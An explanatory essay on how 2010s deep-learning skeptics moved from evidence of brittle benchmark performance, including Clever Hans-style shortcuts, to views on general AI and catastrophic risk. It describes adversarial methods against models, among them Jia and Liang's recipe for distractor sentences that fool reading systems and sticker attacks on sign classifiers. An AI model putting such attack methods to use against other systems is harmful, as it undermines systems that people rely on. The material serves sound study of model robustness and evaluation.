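# From shallow benchmark success to low catastrophic risk: the argument of the 2010s deep-learning skeptics

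## What did the Clever Hans findings show about deep learning in the 2010s?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) out of neural networks, which are large webs of simple numerical units whose connections a computer gradually adjusts as it works through examples. The idea is decades old, but it became the leading technique in AI only after 2012, when a neural network set a new record at recognising objects in photographs. Over the rest of the decade, deep networks transcribed speech, translated between languages and beat the best human players at Go. Many people in the field began to say they might live to see general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can.

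Other researchers thought this premature, including Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, his co-author Ernest Davis, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute. They pointed to experiments in which networks with excellent test scores failed when experimenters changed the test slightly. They took these failures as a sign that the systems lacked understanding, by which they meant using concepts and background knowledge in ways that carry over to new situations. From there they argued that general AI was far off and, in some of their writings, that a catastrophe caused by autonomous AI was unlikely or not worth preparing for. The experiments bear directly only on whether the systems understood what they were doing, so the claims about general AI and catastrophe need further argument.

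Researchers often call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse of that name. The answer is right, but it comes from an incidental cue instead of the ability the test was meant to measure.

### The horse and the questioner

Hans was a horse who lived in Berlin with von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had given him lessons for years. By 1904 Hans was answering questions in public by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to add, read, spell, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none.

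Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of the psychologist Carl Stumpf, tested the horse that autumn. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes posing each kind of question sometimes with the questioner knowing the answer and sometimes without. Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time when the questioner knew which number card the horse was looking at, and 8% of the time when nobody present could see the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. The two men then repeated every sum with the total known, and he got 29 of 31.

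So the answers came from the people. To find out how, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the signal. After asking a question, a person leans forward very slightly to watch the hoof, then jerks their head up by a tiny amount when the count reaches the right number. Hans began tapping when the questioner leaned forward and stopped when the head jerked up. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making them on purpose. When he asked for three plus four and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times.

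Two details carry over to machines. First, more of the usual performances would never have exposed the horse, because the questioner in them knew the answer. Pfungst had to separate the cue from the task. Second, although Hans hadn't learned arithmetic, he had learned something real and rather difficult, which was to read movements that a professional horse trainer had missed.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces how the horse's name passed from animal psychology into machine learning. Machine learning researchers were using it by the end of the 2010s, as in the title of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

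### Why an ordinary test misses the cue

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, uses handwritten digits to explain how a network is trained. The network receives the pixels of an image, passes numbers through several layers of units, and outputs a category ("this is a 2"). Each training image comes with its correct label. An algorithm called back-propagation works out how the connections should change to bring the output closer to that label, and the computer repeatedly makes these small changes across the whole collection. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should get from image to label, so any rule that produces the right labels will do.

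Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well a network has been trained. They usually split one large collection of examples at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. This exposes a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a cue running through the whole collection, because the cue is in the test part too.

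In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. All three rules would score highly on a test set from the same source, so such a test could not show which one the network had learned. When Geirhos and colleagues put the shapes in other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position.

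"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) uses the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on the benchmark but fails when an incidental cue is missing or different. In one real case it describes, a network recognised cows well on grass but badly on a beach. In another, a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, which a metal token on the scan could identify. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, this was enough for a fairly good score.

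### Jeff Dean and the Super Bowl

The experiment that best shows the method tested reading comprehension. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a stretch of words in the paragraph. The F1 score measures how much the words of a given answer overlap with those of the correct one. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7 out of 100 and people scored 91.2, so the system seemed to read almost as well as people.

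*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether systems could still answer questions about a paragraph after one irrelevant sentence was added to the end. In one example, the paragraph said that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the system had to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly, but it changed its answer to Jeff Dean when the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added.

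They produced such sentences by recipe:

1. Alter the question by swapping names, numbers and adjectives for near neighbours or opposites, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same general type as the true one. Here it was "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
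4. Have paid crowdworkers repair the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

This yields up to five usable sentences per question, and the attack keeps the one that lowers the system's F1 score the most. If $v((p,q,a),f)$ is the F1 score of a system $f$ on paragraph $p$, question $q$ and true answer $a$, the ordinary score is the average of $v((p,q,a),f)$ over the test set. Jia and Liang's adversarial score is the average of $v(A(p,q,a,f),f)$, where $A$ is the procedure that adds the sentence.

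The mean score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and even the best system dropped to 46.6. Marcus quoted the two means, rounded to 75% and 36%, when he argued that what deep learning extracts from data is more superficial than it looks.

That fall would mean little if the new sentences also confused people, so Jia and Liang tested human readers, whose scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that loss comes from counting only the worst of several attempts, which gives people more chances to slip. When a single sentence chosen at random was added instead, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems still scored only about 47 on average. Brittleness is this kind of large loss of performance after a small change in the input that would not trouble a person.

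The four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence. They seem to have been selecting the passage that shared the most words with the question, which in ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs usually contains the answer. One of the sixteen systems was a simple statistical baseline with no deep network, and it also lost more than half its score (50.4 to 23.2). That suggests the fault lay partly in what the benchmark rewarded and not only in deep learning.

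### Moved paddles, altered signs and an elephant

The skeptics' standard game-playing example was Breakout, the Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a DeepMind method that learns by trial and error from the game's score, on the standard version, then tested it on altered versions without further training. With the paddle raised by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.60 points per game from the screen image alone and 11.10 when it also received the positions of the objects. With a wall placed mid-screen, it averaged 9.55 from the image alone and 8.00 with the positions. Their own method, Schema Networks, scored 41.42 with the raised paddle and 35.22 with the wall. Marcus used these results to dispute a popular video's claim that DeepMind's earlier Atari system had realised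 that tunnelling through the bricks was the best strategy.

This evidence is weaker than the reading result. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so we can't tell how far its performance fell. They averaged the best two of its five training runs, and the scores varied widely from game to game (the 0.60 has a standard deviation of 20). They also worked at Vicarious, a company presenting a rival approach. Still, A3C's performance probably did fall, and Marcus reports that researchers at his own start-up saw much the same thing in a slalom game.

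Image networks could fail in stranger ways when shown adversarial images, which are altered on purpose, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels them. Jia and Liang point out that these networks reacted to changes that don't matter, nearly the reverse of the reading systems they had studied, which overlooked changes that do. An adversarial image may not reveal any cue that a person could name. But Geirhos and colleagues count as shortcuts certain fine-grained patterns, almost invisible to people, that networks pick up from a dataset and use to tell its categories apart.

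The case that worried the public involved a stop sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack that used only black and white stickers on a real sign. The target network gave the label the attackers wanted in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving vehicle. Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, a reprint of her New York Times op-ed of November 2018, describes such stickers as deceiving "a self-driving car's vision system". That goes further than the experiment, which targeted a classifier, a program that names the road sign in a picture. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), found what its title states.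 *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a later paper on a related attack, reports both findings. The stickers therefore showed that a good sign classifier could be made to fail in the physical world, but it remained doubtful whether a car of the time would have run the stop sign.

Object detectors also failed without any attacker. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. A state-of-the-art detector missed the elephant entirely at many positions and reported a chair at one. Its output also changed for objects the elephant did not touch. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

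Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how common this was by sliding pasted objects across 29 images and counting the positions at which what the detector found in the rest of the image no longer matched the original. By a fairly loose standard of matching, this happened at 20.6% of positions. In many of these cases the pasted object was simply covering something, and when they excluded every position where it did so, the figure was 4.5%. That is still odd behaviour for a vision system, but it is far rarer than the pictures suggest.

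They also offer several mundane explanations. A pasted object has unnaturally sharp edges, unlike anything in the training photographs. The detector also uses features from an object's surroundings when classifying it, which they traced in a case where it labelled a half-hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box around the cat changed nothing. Also blanking the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat changed the label to "cat", and then adding random noise outside the box changed it to "dog". The experiment itself points to specific mechanisms, though it may well be right to say that such a system lacks understanding.

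The example closest to the horse is in Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), and is retold in the Christian Science Monitor's review, *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*. A graduate student trained a network to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. It seemed to work, but it was sorting by whether the background was blurred. Nature photographers focus on the animal, which blurs the background, so in his collection a blurred background nearly always came with an animal. Mitchell comments that a machine will learn whatever statistical association the data contain, including one that has nothing to do with the task. As the review tells it, the story is an anecdote without numbers, but it shows that a cue can arise without anyone intending it, as von Osten's head movements did.

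### A strong model at chance

By 2019 the systems were better, which raised the question of whether stronger networks still took shortcuts. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT, a network that Google had trained on a great deal of text and that other researchers then adapted to particular tasks. Each item in their test gives a claim (Google is not a harmful monopoly), a reason (people can choose not to use Google) and two candidate assumptions, and the system must complete the argument by picking the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In this example, the right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

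BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people who had no training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious, because the items require knowledge of the world that nobody had given BERT. They found that the word "not" was the strongest clue to the right answer. In 64% of the items it appeared in only one of the two candidates, and that candidate was correct 61% of the time. Other common words were weaker clues. When they hid the claim and the reason, so that BERT saw only the two candidates and had no argument to complete, its best run still reached 71%.

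Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to cues in the claims and reasons. That breakdown is a little too neat, since it uses the best of twenty runs each time and the medians don't add up as well. Their next experiment provides stronger evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the formerly wrong candidate became the right one. Every telltale word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, while the difficulty of the reasoning stayed the same. BERT's mean score fell to 50%, which is chance level, and its best run fell to 53%.

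"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Like Hans, BERT was good at learning the wrong thing. The paper also called it "a very strong learner", because it relied less on the word "not" than weaker systems did and had found subtler combinations of cues.

### From the score to the ability

Such an experiment shows that the score overstated the ability. The tester needs no theory of what understanding is, only to keep the task, remove the cue and measure how much of the performance remains. Niven and Kao's balanced test is about as clean as this kind of evidence gets. The Breakout scores are much less clean, and the student's blurred backgrounds serve better as an illustration than as proof.

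It is a separate question whether the same kind of network could acquire the missing ability with other training or at a larger scale. Jia and Liang tested one possibility by retraining one of their systems on paragraphs that already contained distracting sentences. Its score under the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a system without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to distrust names like Jeff Dean. This result supports the skeptics, since the retraining apparently replaced one shortcut with another, but it covers only one fix to one system and left many other approaches to try.

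The other evidence available at the time was mixed. Geirhos and colleagues judged that enlarging a dataset by some orders of magnitude does not by itself remove shortcuts. They also noted that a network with a different internal layout could not have used position to tell stars from moons, so a builder can rule out at least some shortcuts by design. BERT's skill with subtle cues might mean that stronger networks will find ever better-hidden shortcuts, or that a strong network would learn the real task once the data offered no easier way to score well. BERT had seen only 1,210 training examples of the argument task, and they contained many shortcuts.

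Mitchell argued in an op-ed that deeper networks and larger datasets alone were unlikely to produce understanding, and Marcus thought that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques. But in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) acknowledged that researchers were still debating whether more layers and training data could bring understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. The experiments could not settle that debate, because each had tested particular networks, trained in a particular way on the data available at the time.

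## How did Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis get from brittle networks to doubts about dangerous AI?

Marcus was writing about distant dangers before most of these experiments took place. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2013), a short essay for the website Edge, he argued that people pay too little attention to unclear long-term risks, partly because vivid information moves them more than abstract information does, and partly because they discount the distant future.

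Around that time, Marcus also wanted to write about the threat from AI for *The New Yorker*. His editor advised against it because it would sound like science fiction and hurt his reputation as a sober scientist. Marcus replied that the subject was really important, and after some back and forth he published something on it, though less than he had wanted. He told this story to the economist Russ Roberts in a December 2014 interview, which the blog Afflictor reprints in part.

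In PBS's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from around the time of the film *Her*, Marcus guessed that it might take 50 or 100 years to build robots that could do almost anything as well as people. He said machines lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that humans apply without instruction, and he did not think that finding correlations in ever more data would supply it. This is an early form of his later case against deep learning. But when the interviewer asked whether people should be afraid of robots, he said he wasn't sure either way, and that nobody had proof the machines would stay under control. He wanted people to start investing "sooner rather than later" in technology to keep robots from causing harm.

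These views are compatible. If general AI is decades away and nobody knows how to control it, researchers have decades to find out. But Marcus already had a low opinion of current AI when he was calling for work on the risk.

### Weak programs with a lot of control

Late in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking suggested that AI might threaten the human species, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Marcus responded in the Wall Street Journal with *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*. He granted that the two men had a point but said the danger to human existence was many decades away. He wrote that computers could land airplanes but couldn't learn a new video game as a teenager can. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) objected that software from DeepMind had already mastered Breakout and other Atari games. In 2018,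 Marcus disputed how much that line of software had learned about Breakout.

The essay also warned about a more immediate danger. In a passage that OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) quotes, Marcus pointed out that a machine given enough power can do great damage without being superintelligent (far better than the best humans in practically every field). His example was the stock market, where minor bugs had cost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes. He asked what would happen when nearly perfect software controlled cars as well as trades. His remedies included laws on automated systems in risky uses and more money for program verification, which means mathematically proving that a program does what its designers specified.

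On this reasoning, the harm a program can do depends mainly on what it controls and how reliably it works. A brittle system would be more dangerous in charge of a train than a robust one, so the shallowness of current AI is a reason for concern, at least about accidents.

In *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2014), an episode of the podcast EconTalk, Roberts observed that nobody was close to a machine that could think or improve itself, and asked why people were suddenly so obsessed with the threat. Marcus replied, "I actually think we should be worried." He agreed that nothing too exciting would happen within ten years, but said that nobody knew how to control the machines that would come later, and that they would be more dangerous the more autonomy they had. A coding error in a game on his phone might crash the phone, he said, while the same sort of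 error in a program connected to the stock market or the railways could do real damage. He expected people to hand over more and more control to machines, and he knew of no theory of how to regulate that.

Marcus thought Hawking had been too certain. He took it for granted that machines would eventually be smarter than people, but thought they might neither care about us nor wish us harm. He argued that computers had been getting smarter for decades without showing any interest in our property or our health. This is little reassurance, since by his own account the computers of 2014 were nothing like the machines Hawking had in mind. Marcus seems to have been aware of this, as he added that computers had been indifferent "so far".

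After that, Marcus wrote less about risk. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) considers three ways people might finally build thinking machines: building bigger and faster computers, finding better learning algorithms and more data, or working out what evolution did in constructing the human brain. He favored the third. Decades of faster chips had produced programs that could give you movie times, and big data had produced translation software that couldn't answer a basic question about the text it had just translated. He thought that people are born with strong assumptions about the world that let them learn from very little, and that AI researchers were not getting much closer to understanding those assumptions. The essay doesn't discuss danger. In another piece for Edge, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, written while he headed the start-up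 Geometric Intelligence, he said his current worry was whether AI was really making progress.

### Interpolation without extrapolation

Marcus made his fullest technical case in his January 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. It lists ten problems with deep learning and traces many of them to one cause.

The most relevant part of Marcus's argument begins with the altered Breakout games, which he calls transfer tests, and Jia and Liang's added sentences. He concludes that the game-playing system had no concept of a wall and had instead learned to approximate breaking through walls "within a narrow set of highly trained circumstances". He attributes the popular video's claim about tunnelling to what animal psychologists call overattribution, or crediting a creature with too much. He calls such solutions "superficial", meaning that they work only under conditions close to those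 of the training.

Several other problems concern things that people learn from hardly any examples. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, you know at once whether you have one. A deep network had no way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition like this. It also couldn't answer questions like those Marcus and Davis had collected in a review of commonsense reasoning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. When Marcus wrote the paper, he knew of nobody who had tried to get deep learning to answer such questions.

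To explain why all this happens, Marcus returned to an experiment he had run in 1997. He gave a small network the simple task of learning the identity function, $f(x)=x$, which returns whatever number it is given. He represented each number in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, so 7 turned on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained the network only on even numbers, then tested it on even and odd ones.

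The network was correct on the even numbers it was trained on and on some new ones, such as 6 and 14. It failed on every odd number, returning 14 for 15, for example.

The network was trained only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary, so the input unit for the last digit was never on and the correct output for that digit was always "off". Back-propagation changes a connection from an input unit only when that unit is on, so training never adjusted the connections from the last digit's input unit. The network also learned to keep the last output unit off whatever the input. When it received 15, which is 1111, it copied the first three digits and gave 0 for the fourth, producing 1110, or 14.

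Marcus describes this geometrically. If each digit is a coordinate, every number is a point in space, and the training examples form a cloud. He called the region around them the training space. The networks could interpolate, or answer for new points within that region, but could not extrapolate to points outside it. All the even numbers lie on one side of the space, where the last coordinate is 0, and all the odd numbers lie on the other. Marcus tried adding units, adding layers, and training the network on odd numbers in a different context, but none of these helped. People do this sort of thing easily. In 1999, Marcus, Vijayan and other colleagues found that seven-month-old babies could pick up an abstract rule from two minutes of examples and apply it to words they had never heard.

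The network's rule fitted its training data perfectly. "Copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" give the same answer for every even number in binary, so the examples didn't favour either rule. The experiment resembles the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues, where shape and position had both given the right answer in training. A person assumes that the last digit works like the rest, but this network had separate connections for each digit and nothing that made it treat them alike.

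That also suggests a limit to what the experiment proves. A network that applied the same small set of connections to every digit would have copied the last one correctly. Image networks do something similar through convolution, which lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Marcus acknowledged that convolution solves one class of problems like his, but said it was not a general solution. The outcome therefore depended on how the builder had arranged the network, and the dispute was over whether builders could find arrangements that worked for language and reasoning as convolution does for images.

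Marcus thought that networks in 2017 were failing in the same way as those of 1997, but on a larger scale. They still did well on inputs close to their training data and broke down on inputs further from it. He wrote that deep learning had "as yet" no general solution to this problem, so researchers would need other kinds of technique to reach general AI. He proposed keeping deep learning for perception and joining it to symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and variables. For example, a line of code that returns $x$ works as well for 15 as for 14, because it applies to any value of the variable. He admitted that symbolic systems had often proved brittle too, but pointed out that researchers had developed them when far less data and computing power were available.

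The argument moves from what deep learning can't do "as yet" to what general AI will "need", without fully supporting that step. Marcus was careful to describe the present, putting "thus far" in the headings of nine of his ten problems. But his claim that general AI needs something else requires networks to keep failing outside their training space. Even if they do, the training space might be made so large that little of practical importance remains outside it. Marcus acknowledged this early in the paper, writing that with infinite data and infinite computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". He thought the real world would always fall short of that, because language and daily life contain too much novelty. Testing a network trained on a few even numbers can't show how far short it would fall.

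### One parenthesis on the apocalypse

The 2018 paper's section on risks is about the risks of hype. The first is another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest like the one in the 1970s, which followed a British report that judged AI too brittle and narrow to be of practical use. Marcus thought it could happen again if driverless cars disappointed investors. Facebook had already cut back M, its general-purpose assistant, to a small set of tasks such as calendar entries.

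He then mentions "other serious fears" besides the apocalyptic ones, which he says in a parenthesis still seem for now to be the stuff of science fiction. The paper contains nothing else on catastrophic risk. It gives no argument or probability for the remark and doesn't connect it to the transfer tests or to $f(15)=14$. The words "for now" also limit the remark to the present, and a reader can't tell how long that might last because the paper doesn't estimate when general AI will arrive.

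Marcus's own largest fear was that the field would get caught in a local minimum. In network training, this happens when an algorithm that improves a solution by small steps gets stuck at one that no small step improves, although a much better solution exists elsewhere. He worried that researchers would do the same with deep learning, refining a limited kind of model because it gave quick results and missing the route to more robust AI. He hoped that better AI would bring automated scientific discovery and better medicine.

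One of Marcus's suggestions in his 2018 paper bears on risk, although he doesn't say so. He was impressed by how children set themselves tasks, such as climbing through the back of a chair, and then work out how to do them. He wrote that major progress might quickly follow if researchers could build systems that set their own goals and reasoned about them in this way. In 2014 he had told Roberts that machines become more dangerous as they gain autonomy, but he didn't return to that worry when he recommended a kind of autonomy as a research goal in 2018.

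### *Rebooting AI* and the question of trust

Marcus and Davis published *Rebooting AI* in September 2019. In the publisher's summary of their argument, AI had succeeded in closed systems with fixed rules, but the real world is open-ended, and a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* does not mean that superintelligent machines are imminent. The publisher adds that we won't need to worry about "machine overlords" if we are wise along the way. The promise is conditional and comes from a text written to sell the book, but it makes low risk part of the message.

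Marcus and Davis wanted to give machines common sense, including a grasp of time, space and causality. In *Rebooting AI*, a short review of their book, McLaughlin (2019) summarises their argument that machines that understood such concepts could follow general instructions, for instance that a robot may not injure a human being. In *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, an interview with Violante that autumn, Marcus explained that a machine has to understand what "harm" is before it can weigh the risks and benefits of its actions, and that current systems had no way of doing so. He treated this lack of understanding as a safety problem in itself, as he had in his Wall Street Journal essay.

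Davis said the book's chapter "Trust" sets out his and Marcus's opinions on AI safety at length, and he called those opinions "pretty much convergent". He said the book argues that any intelligence comparable to ours would need common sense, and he thought a machine with common sense would see the foolishness of the disasters that safety researchers describe. Together with the claim about distance, this gives two reasons not to worry. Machines without common sense are a long way from rivalling people, and machines with it would know better than to cause a catastrophe. The brittleness experiments support only the first reason, because they tested systems that lacked common sense and so can't show how a system that had it would behave.

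When Violante asked which of the problems with AI kept him up at night, Marcus said it was that people put so much emphasis on "unlikely scenarios (like robots taking over the world)". He wanted them to think about making AI smart enough to trust with driving or caring for old people. Marcus had earlier taken the threat more seriously. He had urged his editor to let him write about it, and in 2014 he had said that people should be worried, though he called Hawking's fear too simple.

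In the published interview he gives no reason for calling the scenario unlikely. Elsewhere in the conversation he says that robots won't pass for human within the next twenty years and that current systems lack any real understanding of the world, which suggests a reason. But the prediction about robots covers only twenty years, and "unlikely" could mean unlikely soon or unlikely ever. Marcus did expect general AI to arrive eventually. In Fridman's podcast episode *Gary Marcus*, also about the book, he said that human-level intelligence would come "at some point", although progress was linear at best and in some areas close to zero. He described common sense as the step holding back many others and thought that many things would speed up fairly quickly once machines had it, so on his view slow progress could end rather suddenly.

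Elsewhere, while promoting the book, Marcus again emphasized the use of weak systems in responsible jobs. In a talk for Big Think, he said it was risky and probably foolish to let what he called a "glorified calculator" help decide who should go to jail or get a job. In The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, he called for laws and industry standards that require good engineering practices. His practical advice had changed less than his tone, since he had also wanted regulation and better engineering in 2014.

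### Davis's one in a hundred

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had worked for decades on representing commonsense knowledge in programs. He had criticised the case for catastrophic risk well before the book. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) reviewed *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that human-level AI would lead fairly soon to an almost omnipotent machine and perhaps to disaster. Davis found several flaws in this argument, above all the assumption that making such a machine behave ethically would be especially difficult.

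AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, asked Davis for an interview because of that review. The interviewer, Long (2019), was collecting arguments from people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), held on 9 August 2019, Davis put the probability that autonomous AI would be "one of our major problems within the next two hundred years" at less than one in a hundred.

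A major problem need not be a catastrophe, so Davis would presumably have given a catastrophe an even lower probability. But his estimate covers only AI acting autonomously. He thought there was a fairly large probability that people would use AI destructively and cause serious harm. He considered cybercrime, insecure devices connected to the internet, fake news and autonomous weapons much more urgent than the long-term work Long was asking about. He also expected AI systems to often do the wrong thing because of carelessness and bad design, and wanted engineers to plan for failure as they do with any other machine.

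He said he would be surprised if AI reached human level in all areas within 50 years. He named three main barriers: nobody knew how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world, nobody knew how to represent the meaning of language and visual input, and there was no good theory of learning. He didn't think deep learning was aimed at these problems. He thought the field would have to change direction substantially, and he expected the solutions to take decades even after that.

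Long asked Davis whether these views drove his opinions about risk. Davis said they certainly informed his opinions, since they affected how urgent the matter was and what the actual problems were likely to be. This is the clearest link either Marcus or Davis drew between the limits of current AI and the importance of the risk.

But the timeline can't account for most of his estimate. Let $A$ be the event that human-level AI arrives within two hundred years, and $D$ the event that autonomous AI becomes a major problem in that time. Since $P(D)$ is at least $P(A) \times P(D \mid A)$, Davis's figure implies

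$$P(D \mid A) < \frac{0.01}{P(A)}.$$

He gave no value for $P(A)$. If he thought it was 50%, he must have put the chance of a major problem, given human-level AI, below 2%. If he thought it was 20%, that chance would still have to be below 5%. The timeline alone could explain his figure only if he thought human-level AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving in two centuries, which would be odd for someone who expected researchers to solve the main problems within decades of changing direction. The number was a spoken guess, not a calculation, but it shows that he was also relying on reasons besides the timeline.

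Davis gave several reasons for doubting that AI would be dangerous. Besides the expected benefits of common sense, he rejected what he took to be the assumption of Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". If you put a genius from 2019 into a Neolithic village, he said, the villagers could still kill him. Long mentioned the critic Rob Bensinger's reply that a visitor to the distant past could gain a great deal of power by knowing things the locals did not. Bensinger had also let the visitor bring any modern technology he wanted, which makes the case rather different. Davis said he had missed or forgotten the reply, so the conversation didn't settle the point.

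Davis also thought it was not very difficult to design a machine with an off switch that the machine can't block. He allowed two exceptions: machines that malicious people had built to resist, and machines that would be very disruptive to switch off, such as one running the power grid. The second exception might cover many of the most capable systems if Marcus was right in 2014, when he said he expected people to give machines more and more control.

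Long then asked what evidence would change Davis's mind. Davis said that startling progress towards understanding would shorten his timeline, and "that makes the problem harder". Asked for examples, he pointed to his paper on science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers. He would be impressed by a system that could answer all the questions in such a collection, or by a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it.

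He would also reconsider if certain kinds of AI system proved inherently prone to malevolence or to pursuing purposes of their own. He called this an empirical question and thought it wildly unlikely, though not unimaginable. He also raised the possibility of uncontrolled development by people, and said the amount of malice among hackers always amazed him.

### How much of the inference belongs to each man

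Marcus's statements support at most a judgement about priorities, that AI was too weak for apocalyptic fears to deserve much attention yet, and the evidence for even that comes mainly from his 2019 interviews. He did not deduce low catastrophic risk from the failures of deep networks. In 2013 and 2014 he held that AI was narrow and general AI far off, and he wanted work on the danger to start early. In 2018, with much better evidence of brittleness, he dismissed apocalyptic fears in a parenthesis, without argument. By 2019 he was calling a robot takeover unlikely and complaining about the attention it received. He never published a low probability in these years comparable to Davis's.

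Davis believed that current AI was far from understanding anything, which explains why he saw no urgency. The low probability he stated, one in a hundred, depended much more on his views about power, off switches and machine ethics. He had objected to Bostrom on machine ethics in 2014, three years before the Breakout and reading experiments. The evidence he said would change his mind also bore on timing and safety separately. A program that understood films would have shortened his timeline but left his case for the safety of advanced AI mostly intact. Overturning that case would have required finding AI systems that tended to pursue purposes of their own.

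## How did Melanie Mitchell and other researchers reach similar conclusions?

Davis kept his doubts about current AI fairly separate from his reasons for thinking advanced AI would be safe. Melanie Mitchell similarly separated the two subjects in a pair of op-eds. In November 2018 she described the brittleness of deep networks at length and mentioned superintelligence in only one sentence. In October 2019 she wrote almost entirely about superintelligence and cited no studies of brittleness.

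### The barrier of meaning

Mitchell took the theme of her 2018 op-ed from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". She argued that machines don't grasp what a situation means, as people do. As evidence, she cited several of the brittleness experiments, including Jia and Liang's test with added sentences and the one that put an elephant in a picture of a living room.

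She also described two mistakes made by everyday products. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded man" in "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "bear headed man". Google Translate translated a sentence about putting a pig in a pen using the French word for a writing pen. Nobody had tampered with the input in either case. The words were ambiguous, and a person would have resolved the ambiguity without noticing, for instance by knowing roughly how big a pig is. These mistakes are fairly direct evidence that the products lacked such knowledge, although two examples can't show how often such products go wrong.

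Mitchell inferred from this that the programs do not understand their inputs or outputs in any humanlike way. She said people do because they have common sense and can form abstract concepts and make analogies. Researchers had tried for decades to give machines these abilities, with little progress. She was therefore "certain" that the forecasts of optimists such as Mark Zuckerberg and Shane Legg would fall short. Zuckerberg, of Facebook, had said in 2015 that his company wanted to beat human-level vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years, and Legg, of DeepMind, had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s.

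The experiments show that something is missing, but not how long it will take to supply. To judge that, Mitchell relied on the field's slow progress on common sense and on earlier predictions of human-level AI that she had watched fail. She thought the field would probably have to turn away from ever bigger networks and datasets and go back to studying intelligence itself.

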